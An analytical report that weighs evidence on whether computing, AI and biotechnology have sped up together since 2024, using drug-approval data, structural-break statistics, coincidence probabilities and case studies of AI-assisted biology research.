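Approval counts show how strong the recovery was. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved an average of 32 new drugs a year from 2010 to 2014, 44 from 2015 to 2019 and 49 from 2020 to 2024. The average grew by about 7% a year between the first two periods and 2% a year between the last two. These counts exclude vaccines and gene therapies, which a different part of the agency handles.

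One year's count is a poor guide to the trend, since drug approvals went from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. Even if the underlying rate stayed at 49 a year, chance would typically move the count by about seven. The rise from 44 to 49 could also be due to chance. At 2% a year, approvals would take over 30 years to double, and productivity would fall again if research spending grew faster than 2% after inflation.

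Most of the delay comes after the laboratory work. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report from the trade group BIO and two data companies, tracked drugs through the three phases of human trials. About 52% passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 29% passed phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 58% of the drugs that remained passed phase III, the large trials that regulators rely on. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs that got through all three phases, so a drug entering trials had a 7.9% chance of approval. An earlier BIO report put this chance at 9.6% for 2006 to 2015. Successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase I to approval.

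Most drugs approved in 2026 entered trials around 2016. If better tools doubled the number of good candidates entering trials this year, approvals would not rise as a result until the mid-2030s, long after the question for version 3 resolves. We can therefore learn almost nothing from flat approvals today about whether laboratory biology has sped up since 2024.

Long trials also limit the gains from faster laboratory work. If finding and testing a candidate takes four years and the trials take 10.5, removing the four years would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. Better success rates would help more. Doubling the share of drugs that pass phase II would double approvals from the same number of candidates. This would be a one-time gain, enough to offset nine years of decline on Scannell's trend.

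### AI-designed drugs in trials

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) provides the first evidence on success rates. Of the AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase I, 80–90% had passed, well above the usual rate. Only ten had finished phase II, and four of them had passed. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the industry's normal 29% is well within that range.

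The phase I result makes sense because software can help chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body breaks down too quickly, the main problems that phase I reveals. Phase II, where most drugs fail, tests whether the chosen target matters in the disease.

The most closely watched case is rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target and design the molecule. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Other drugs have done worse. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in phase II in 2023, and Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels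 in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

The number of successes also depends on what qualifies as AI. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase III. Its inventors relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, which counts as AI on some lists but not others. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from the start. A forecast about AI-designed medicines needs a definition and a list of candidates set in advance, or a drug could be added later because it succeeded.

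### Which series are steep now

The table puts the main series on one scale.

| Series | Kind of measure | Recent pace | Against earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for protein language models | Input | Doubles every 6 months | Probably slower than before 2021 |
| Computing power for specialised biology models | Input | Doubles every 11 months | Probably slower than before 2022 |
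| Cost of sequencing, NHGRI, 2015 to 2022 | Price | Halves every 5 years | Much slower than 2007 to 2012 |
| Ultima's advertised genome, 2024 to 2026 | Price | Halves every 3.6 years | Too short to compare |
| Lowest gene-synthesis price, 2014 to 2026 | Price | Halves every 11 years | Slower |
| New drugs approved in the US | Output | Doubles in over 30 years | Slower than in the 2010s |

Of the biotechnology series, only computing power for biological AI is growing steeply. It measures how much computation developers buy, so it overlaps with the growth in AI chips already counted under computing.

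People who say that biotechnology is on the steep part of its growth usually cite the falling cost of DNA sequencing, as Diamandis and Deloitte do. Measuring from 2001 makes that cost seem to fall much faster than it has over the past decade. If it had kept halving every 14 months after May 2022, as it did on average from 2001, a genome would cost $38 in October 2026. At the average pace since 2015, it would cost $285. Wisconsin charges its researchers about $180, which is below the slower forecast but nearly five times the faster one.

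Biotechnology's total output has grown steadily. Stanford's review cites a McKinsey projection that the field's economic impact will double about every seven years, or grow about 10% a year. According to the review, this would match its past record. That is fast for an industry, but because the rate is unchanged, the projection does not forecast a speed-up.

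## Finding when growth changed, and whether the dates coincide

Versions 2 and 3 of the claim are about whether each field's growth rate rose and whether the rises began within three years of one another. Economists have spent decades developing better ways to answer such questions than pointing to a bend on a chart, as people often do. They developed these methods mostly to find out when growth in output or productivity changed, but the methods also work on chip sales and sequencing costs.

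### One line or two

The simplest model of a series is a straight line through its logarithms, y = a + b·t, where b is the growth rate. The alternative is a pair of lines that meet at a break date τ:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Before τ the last term is zero, so the growth rate is b. After τ the rate is b + c, so growth speeds up if c is positive and slows down if c is negative. The analyst fits a, b and c by least squares for every possible τ, except those so near either end that one line would be fitted to only a few points. The estimated break date is the τ with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS).

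A pair of lines can never fit worse than a single line, because c can be zero. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters. Two common scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, do this as follows, and lower is better:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. The single line has two parameters and the pair has four, counting the date of the change. With 17 data points, the pair has to cut the squared error by 21% to score better on AIC and by 28% to score better on BIC.

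Epoch AI used this method on the ECI. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and tried 5,000 break dates in the middle 80% of the period. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90%. The second line removed about 42% of the squared error, so the two-line model scored better on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI translates the gap in BIC into a factor of 5.7 in favour of two lines, which implies an 85% chance of a break if both models were equally likely beforehand.

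### The cost of searching for the date

The textbook significance test, the F-test, assumes that the analyst chose the date of the change before seeing the data. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one is more likely to get a significant result by chance.

*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) shows how often a search for a break can find one that isn't there. Some economists believed that the trend in American output had changed after the war, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano fitted two models without a break to quarterly data from 1948 to 1987, one with a fixed trend and one that behaves like a random walk, and generated 1,000 artificial series from each. He then searched every artificial series for its best break date and applied the usual test at the 5% level. The test should have found a false break in 5% of the series, but it found one in 98%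 of those with a fixed trend and in practically all the random walks.

The usual threshold of 3.1 for the F statistic was too low for two reasons. First, each quarter's output depends on the last, and the resulting drifts look like changes of trend. Christiano found that this alone raised the right threshold to 5.5 for a date in the middle of the sample that nobody had searched for. Second, searching for the date raised the threshold further, to 10.2. The largest value in the real data was 6.14, for the start of 1950. With a fixed trend, the probability of a value that large is 0.3% according to the textbook test and above 40% according to Christiano's corrected test.

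Even when the search was narrowed to 1973–1978, thresholds that were right for any single date produced false alarms in 17–20% of the series. Christiano adds that people also search informally. If an economist tests only 1973 because a colleague noticed a bend there, the colleague's search also raises the risk of a false alarm.

Donald Andrews published general tests for a change at an unknown date in 1993, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Analyzing sequencing costs requires the extended version because they changed pace in 2008 and again around 2012. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, a review by Hansen (2001), lists tests that distinguish a broken trend from a random walk as a related advance.

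Epoch AI's two-line fit to the ECI, with a break in April 2024, gives an F statistic of about 10. If Epoch AI had fixed that date in advance, chance would produce a value this large less than 1% of the time. An approximate correction for searching the middle 80% of the dates raises this to about 4%, equivalent to making six independent tries. The correction assumes independent errors, but the errors in a series of records are not quite independent, because each record must beat the last. The two-line fit alone is therefore moderate evidence of a speed-up. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves on unseen data also favoured a speed-up, which strengthens the case.

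### How exact the date is

Analysts often use a bootstrap to estimate an interval for a break date. They resample the original points at random with replacement, refit the lines, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The interval is the middle 90% of the resulting dates. For the ECI, it runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines had a better BIC than one in about 80% of the resampled data sets.

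The forecasting question about version 3 counts only breaks from 1 January 2024 onwards. That date lies inside the interval, so a small revision of the index could move the AI break before it. The lower end of the ratio's range, 1.3, is also below the question's threshold of 1.5.

The width of a bootstrap interval depends on rules the analyst sets. When Epoch AI dated the slowdown in computing power for protein language models, it required at least five data points on each side of the break. The estimate was May 2021, with an interval of 22 months. Requiring only three points gave the same estimate but widened the interval to 56 months, and requiring eight narrowed it to 18. Another approach keeps every break date whose two-line fit is not significantly worse than the best one. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, worked out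 the thresholds for this, including for several equations at once.

All these intervals assume that the growth rate changed at a single moment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, warns that real accelerations may be more continuous. If a growth rate climbs over two years, the estimated break falls somewhere in the middle, and there is no point looking for an event that month to explain it. Epoch AI did not compare its two-line fit with a smooth exponential rise in the index. Its later report did include smooth upward-bending curves, and several of them predicted individual measures about as well as a split at the arrival of reasoning models.

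Trend lines that must meet cannot show a sudden jump. Epoch AI dropped this restriction in an analysis of data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. The reasoning line also starts about 4.7 points higher, equal to nine months of progress by the other models.

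Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other line in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A two-line fit can therefore date a break too early when the real change was a jump. This could help explain a puzzle in the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. A fit to METR's time horizons put the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, and the writer could not see how models released in September could have caused it. The jump is only part of the explanation, because several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

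The ECI has risen at a steady pace since the break, and the data show no second speed-up. Thirteen record-setting models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lie close to one straight line. By mid-August the line had risen another 2.5 points, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5. That model's record had stood for about two months, slightly longer than any other since March 2025. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the first two records by reasoning models each stood for more than three months.

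### One date for several series

If several series change for the same reason, an analyst can estimate one date for all of them. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) develops the method and applies it to output growth in three European countries and to growth in consumption, investment and output in the United States. They found that adding more series with the same break narrows the interval around the break date, but using longer series does not.

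Both results follow because only data near the break help to date it. Another twenty years of earlier data would give a more precise estimate of the old growth rate, but they wouldn't help an analyst determine whether growth changed in March or in June. If the growth rate shifts by δ and normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ, the width of the interval for the break date is roughly proportional to σ²/δ², so a shift half as large makes the interval four times as wide. When independent series share a break, their values of δ²/σ² add, so three equally informative series that would each give an 18-month interval alone give one of about six months together.

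Estimating one break date for several series improves the estimate only if the series changed together. Software will fit a common date to any group of series and report a narrow interval around it, even if one series changed in 2008 and another in 2024. Before trusting the common date, an analyst should fit the group again with a separate date for each series. If separate dates fit much better, the series have no common break.

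Agreement between series is also weaker evidence of a speed-up when they rely on the same data. The ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, but they cover many of the same AI systems, tested mostly on tasks that a program can score. Lewis, who doubts that ECI points are equal units of progress, suggests that a shared flaw in measurement may have produced both speed-ups, so they may not corroborate each other.

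A common cause can also produce different dates. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine searched for a common break in several financial series from countries that had opened their stock markets to foreigners. The breaks usually came later than the official reforms, because a reform has no effect until foreign investors respond. AI tools would also take time to change a laboratory's output, which is a reason for version 3 to allow three years.

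Precise dates can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. Estima's *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a set of replication files from a statistics software company, notes that a programming error shifted the published break date by one period. A forecaster should state whether a break date is the last observation at the old growth rate or the first at the new one.

### The dates in the three fields

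The table lists the dated changes in growth. Only the dates in the AI rows and the two rows on biological models come from formal comparisons of curves. The others come from published growth rates or known events, so they have no uncertainty interval.

| Field | Series | Change | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Processor clock speeds | Slower | About 2005 | End of Dennard scaling |
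| Computing | AI computing power sold | Slower | 2024 | Yearly rates, not significant |
| Computing | AI-chip performance per dollar | Faster | Mid-2024 | Three years of data, probably a jump |
| Computing | Largest AI site | Faster | August 2024 | Growth rates before and after |
| AI | ECI | Faster | April 2024 | Two-line fit, interval March 2023 to August 2024 |
| AI | METR's time horizon | Faster | October 2024, or early 2024 | Two separate fits |
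| AI | WeirdML | None | | Eight curves compared |
| Biotechnology | Sequencing cost | Faster | January 2008 | New machines |
| Biotechnology | Sequencing cost | Slower | About 2012 | Published costs |
| Biotechnology | New drugs per research dollar | Falling, then rising | About 2010 | Published trend |
| Biotechnology | Gene-synthesis price | Slower | About 2014 | Price lists |
| Biotechnology | Computing power for protein language models | Slower | May 2021 | Two-line fit, interval December 2020 to October 2022 |
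| Biotechnology | Computing power for specialised biology models | Slower | May 2022 | Two-line fit, interval January 2020 to November 2022 |

AI sped up in 2024, and so did parts of computing, although growth in total sales slowed. The latest speed-ups in biotechnology came around 2008 and 2010, and every dated change since then is a slowdown. In these data, the three fields did not speed up together.

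The biotechnology rows don't show a speed-up since 2024, but they can't rule one out, because the sequencing data end in 2022 and drug approvals lag laboratory work by a decade.

Growth in computing power for specialised biology models slowed in May 2022, while the ECI began rising faster in April 2024 and the largest AI site began growing faster in August 2024. These dates span 27 months, so a list of "turning points" that left out their directions would appear to support version 3, even though growth slowed in the biology series.

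### How often unrelated series coincide

Even three speed-ups within three years could be a coincidence. Suppose that three unrelated series each have one break, equally likely at any time in a period of T years, and let r be 3/T. The chance that all three breaks fall within three years of one another is

3r²(1 − r) + r³ = 3r² − 2r³

The first term covers cases where the earliest break comes more than three years before the end of the period, and r³ covers cases where all three breaks come in the last three years. If each break is equally likely to be a speed-up or a slowdown, the chance that all three are speed-ups is one in eight.

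| Period searched | All three within three years | All three within three years, and all speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 22% | 2.7% |
| 20 years | 6% | 0.8% |

In data since 2019 alone, the dates when growth changed in three unrelated series will therefore fall close together about two times in five. If the changes must also be in the same direction, this drops to one time in 20.

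These figures assume one series per field, but an advocate can usually choose among several. Over the 20-year period, the chance that a particular series speeds up in a particular three-year window is 3/20 × 1/2, or 7.5%. With k series to choose from in each field, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.925ᵏ, and the chance that this happens in all three fields is the cube of that. The last column of the next table gives the chance if the advocate also chooses the window after seeing the data. Its figures below the first row are approximate.

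| Series available per field | Window named in advance | Any three-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | About 13% |
| 5 | 3.4% | Over a third |
| 10 | 16% | About 80% |

Five series per field is realistic, since computing and biotechnology each have at least that many in common use. With five, an advocate free to choose the best series and the best window has more than one chance in three of finding a shared speed-up among unrelated trends. The calculation assumes that every series has a break, which is plausible because Christiano's simulations show that a careless test will find one in almost any series.

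The question about version 3 avoids most of this by naming one series per field and the window in advance. But the 0.04% in the table is too low for this question, because the window begins in 2024 and the ECI's break in that year was already known. Only the computing and biotechnology series are real tests, and the chance that both would speed up by coincidence is 0.075², or about 0.6%. If both do speed up, a common cause (or a cause in one field that affects the others) becomes much more plausible.

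### Whether major innovations come in clusters

The chance calculation treats breaks as independent. If major innovations naturally came in waves, speed-ups in different fields would coincide more often, and Webb and Jordan's "supercycle" would be less surprising. Economists have debated such waves since the 1920s, when Nikolai Kondratiev identified waves of about fifty years in prices and output. Later writers linked these to bunches of major innovations, an idea they credited to Joseph Schumpeter. Silverberg, reviewing the debate in *Long Waves* (2003), doubts that Schumpeter held the idea in that form.

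Random events look clustered. If major innovations arrived at random, at an average rate of two a decade, then over two centuries we would expect about three decades with none and one with five or more. This is a Poisson process, in which the variance of the counts equals their mean. To show clustering, a study has to find more bunching than this process would produce. According to Silverberg, several early studies used tests that were unsuitable for counts of rare events. Some also compared periods chosen for being unusually rich or poor in innovations, which is the same mistake as testing for a break at a date found by searching.

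In *Breaking the waves*, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen combined earlier lists of major innovations, counting each innovation once and using its earliest date. They tested several definitions of clustering and found support only for the weakest, that the counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce. They found no regular period between clusters, and a year rich in innovations did not make the next year more likely to be rich. Silverberg concludes that the clustering is real but appears to be purely random.

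In *Cycles in basic innovations*, De Groot and Franses (2005) fitted repeating waves to yearly counts of innovations from 1764 to 1976. Their results instead suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest would repeat only three and a half times in the data, which is weak evidence for a cycle. A model that combines five wavelengths can also fit a good deal of random bunching.

Silverberg reports that the growth curves of major infrastructures, such as transport and energy systems, followed one another at surprisingly regular intervals of about fifty years. Other technologies spread faster and at irregular intervals. Computing, AI and biotechnology are not obviously infrastructures, although data centres might come to count as one.

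Random clustering makes the counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process, so coincidences happen somewhat more often than the tables above suggest, and the 0.6% is probably a little low. But without a regular period or persistence, a burst of progress in AI is no reason to expect one in biology unless some mechanism connects the two fields.

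## How far the three trends depend on one another

Companies buy chips to build better AI systems and pay for them partly with the revenue from those systems. Biologists train their own AI models on the same kinds of chip. Rising trends in computing, AI and biotechnology are therefore weaker evidence than three independent trends would be. These links also matter for version 4 of the claim, which says that the speed-ups have a common cause.

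### How much three related series are worth

Suppose that each series departs from its trend by a random amount every year, and that the departures of any two series have correlation ρ. Averaging n such series removes only as much noise as averaging this many unrelated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three series count as 1.9 if ρ is 0.3, as 1.5 if it is 0.5 and as 1.2 if it is 0.8.

The correlation has to be between departures from trend, because any two steadily growing quantities are almost perfectly correlated even if they are unrelated. Short series give only a rough estimate of ρ. With ten yearly observations, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Tracing spending is an easier way to see how the fields depend on one another.

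Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in May, according to R&D World's *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom*. Zvi's *AI #192* mentions a new $63 billion debt deal to supply the company with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The debt is more than a year's revenue at May's rate, so the lenders are relying on further growth. If AI systems stopped improving, lenders would have less reason to finance the next round of chips.

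AI companies also pay for a growing share of AI work in biology. R&D World counts six large technology companies that launched or upgraded products for scientists within about 18 months. Many of these products are modelled on the coding agents that have brought in large revenues. Anthropic formed its own biology research group in the spring of 2026. *Institutions are missing AI's real potential for drug discovery* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that researchers from Nvidia and Microsoft helped train Eden, a model built on genetic data from more than a million species.

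Success in AI can also take money away from biotechnology. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic announced an enzyme discovery in September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

### What a fall in AI investment would do

Suppose investors lose confidence and spending on AI chips halves in 2027. If performance per dollar still improves by 49%, buyers will get 0.75 times as much new computing power as in 2026, instead of 2.5 times as much. The total in use will still grow, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.6.

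The effect on AI depends on how much of its progress comes from computing power. If half of it does, and that half slows as much as growth in total computing power, METR's time horizon will double about every six months instead of every four. The slowdown would probably be larger than this, since companies with less money would also cut staff and experiments. But it could be smaller if AI systems speed up AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that they already do so at Anthropic.

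| Series | Present trend | If spending on AI chips halves in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold in the year | 2.5× | 0.75× |
| Total AI computing power | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 6 months |
| Computing power for protein language models | 3.7× | Probably slower |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Falls slowly | Little change |
| New drugs approved in the US | About 49 a year | No change until the 2030s |

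One shock would therefore affect all three fields, but in biotechnology it would mostly affect the series that measures AI. Even that effect is uncertain, because the largest biological models need only about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest general ones, and a slump would make chips cheaper to rent. A university group with its own grant might benefit, while an AI company might close its biology laboratory.

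Biology could also keep benefiting from AI after AI stopped improving. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (2026), LessWrong writer TsviBT asks which tasks today's kind of AI would make 10 or 100 times faster if regulation or a technical plateau halted further progress. His examples of tasks that would speed up only a little are designing novel experiments and understanding concepts.

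### Searching and designing

The largest measured gains are in work done entirely on a computer. Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford University, analysed more than 450 files of data on blood sugar, food and exercise in about 40 minutes. Its senior author, Jure Leskovec, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours, according to Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*. That would make Biomni about 90 times faster, but this is a developer's estimate for one task.

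Protein-structure prediction is the best-known case of AI replacing a slow step. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in a short computer run, while an experimental team might take months or years to determine it. Its effect on research output is harder to measure, because the scientists who adopted it first may already have been more productive than their colleagues. A fairer test is whether research sped up more on proteins for which AlphaFold supplied the first good model than on proteins that already had an experimental structure. Albergotti credits AlphaFold with significant advances in drug discovery but thinks the models must become more accurate before the impact is meaningful.

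AI can also design molecules. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts on some*, but Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets.

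Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of them and 16 worked, according to CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service. A mixture of these phages stopped bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage used as a template, but a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. CAS also estimates that under 1% of genomic research has used AI, so even large gains for the researchers using it would have changed the field's total output little so far.

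### Who made the discovery

Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows how hard it is to say what AI contributed. The company's biologists asked Claude to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

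One AI agent noticed an odd-looking enzyme next to a long row of repeated DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the enzyme's family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The gene-editing tool CRISPR came from a similar pattern. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic credited Claude with the find and said its scientists had given only high-level direction. Nobody yet knows what ART does. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

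Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he is concerned Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knows of no earlier published work on the system.

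The 21 hours are a fair measure of the search if Anthropic is right, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, they leave out the years of human work that pointed Claude towards the answer. They also don't include the work still needed to find out what the enzyme does.

A second discovery raised a similar question in November. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles of unknown function, which biologists had found in animal and plant cells. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers put the candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that the team could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles.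 Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. The biochemist Edward Marcotte was not surprised by the search results and considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance.

Both discoveries relied on large public collections of sequences. According to Yoon and colleagues, these collections now grow about 19% a year. Computing power for protein language models grows 3.7-fold a year, so the models are growing faster than the data available to train them.

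### GPT-5 and the robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested whether AI could also speed up physical experiments. They chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the procedure:

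1. GPT-5 proposes a batch of mixtures.
2. Software checks that the laboratory can make them.
3. Robots prepare the mixtures in plates of 384 tiny wells and measure how much of a fluorescent test protein each one produces.
4. GPT-5 analyses the results and designs the next batch.

In six months the system tested 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in six main rounds. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best published recipe.

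Not all of that was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the published recipe. Results jumped in that round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The $698 was calculated from the published paper rather than from a side-by-side test in Ginkgo's laboratory. The experiment also didn't test a conventional algorithm choosing mixtures for the same robots, which would have shown what GPT-5 added.

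The cost per gram fell because the cost per litre dropped from $1,676 to about $1,280 and the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Each change accounts for about half of the cut. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the published recipe. Ginkgo's procedure fixed both at lower levels, with 25% extract instead of 30% and about 40% less DNA. GPT-5's main achievement was therefore finding chemicals that raised the yield despite the smaller amounts.

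In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the result for only one protein and one system, and that people still had to improve the protocol and handle the chemicals. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

The mixtures usually needed about 20 hours to react, but the six rounds took six months, so most of the time went on other things, such as ordering chemicals, fixing equipment and running plates. The last three rounds took two months, so the cycle got faster. The 40% cut is a single improvement, and only repeated cuts at a faster pace than before would count as a speed-up.

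### Novices at the bench

The study with the strongest design so far found the weakest effect from AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

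Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By a standard calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had raised the completion rate to about 20%, three times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

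The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Later models may do better, and experienced biologists may get more out of them than novices. But the trial measured what people accomplished in hands-on work, unlike the computer-based results above.

Choosing the next experiment is also difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the evidence available at the time of 20 real decisions, taken from laboratory records, and withheld what the laboratory did next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, which fits TsviBT's guess about novel experiment design. The benchmark comes from Gamow Labs, a start-up, and grades agents against what the laboratory decided, which may not always have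 been the best choice.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

The formula given earlier for speeding up part of a job is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It also gives the length of a research programme. If a programme takes T years and AI makes a share s of it f times faster, the new duration is

T × ((1 − s) + s/f)

If AI makes half of a ten-year drug programme ten times faster, that half shrinks from five years to six months. The other half still takes five years, so the whole programme takes 5.5 years, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The table shows how the speed-up changes with the share of the programme that AI accelerates.

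| Share that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant | Overall speed-up if ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 years | 9 years | 1.1× |
| 25% | 7.8 years | 7.5 years | 1.3× |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years | 1.8× |
| 75% | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 3.1× |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year | 5.3× |

The share of the work that is sped up matters much more than how much faster it gets. When the share is 50%, going from ten times faster to instant saves six months, while raising the share to 75% saves more than two years.

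The formula gives the time one programme takes, not the number of medicines approved each year. If companies start the same number of programmes each year, shortening them raises approvals temporarily, and then approvals return to the old yearly rate. To raise the rate permanently, companies must start more programmes or succeed more often. A company that can run 100 programmes at once can start ten a year if each takes ten years, and about 18 if each takes 5.5.

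### Whether decades of biology could fit into a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. If biology were a single programme, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, including most of what now happens in trials. For example, a drug that spends four years in the laboratory and 10.5 in trials would need its trials cut to under 1.5 years, even if the laboratory work were instant.

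Amodei's case doesn't depend on every drug being developed ten times faster, since many programmes can run in parallel and one general discovery can open up many others. He accepts that there are limits, and Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes him listing the main obstacles as data, the speed of the physical world and the intrinsic complexity of biology. The disagreement is about how far AI can reduce them.

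Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects large gains from robots that run laboratories day and night and from AI that finds patterns in huge data sets without a human theory to guide it. Working around the clock gives at most 4.2 times the hours of a 40-hour week. Further gains would have to come from more machines or shorter experiments, and biological processes take hours to days (Asimov Press, *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*). A laboratory can test more cultures at once, but it can't easily make cells divide faster.

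Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building models of ageing human cells, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that missing instruments are a worse problem than slow experiments. He says no instrument can measure a cell quickly and broadly while keeping it alive. Fluorescent tags let a biologist watch a living cell, but only three or four proteins at once. RNA sequencing measures thousands of genes but destroys the cell, so researchers have to piece together a process from different dead cells. Even with more money or better AI, researchers can't run an experiment if the instrument it needs doesn't exist.

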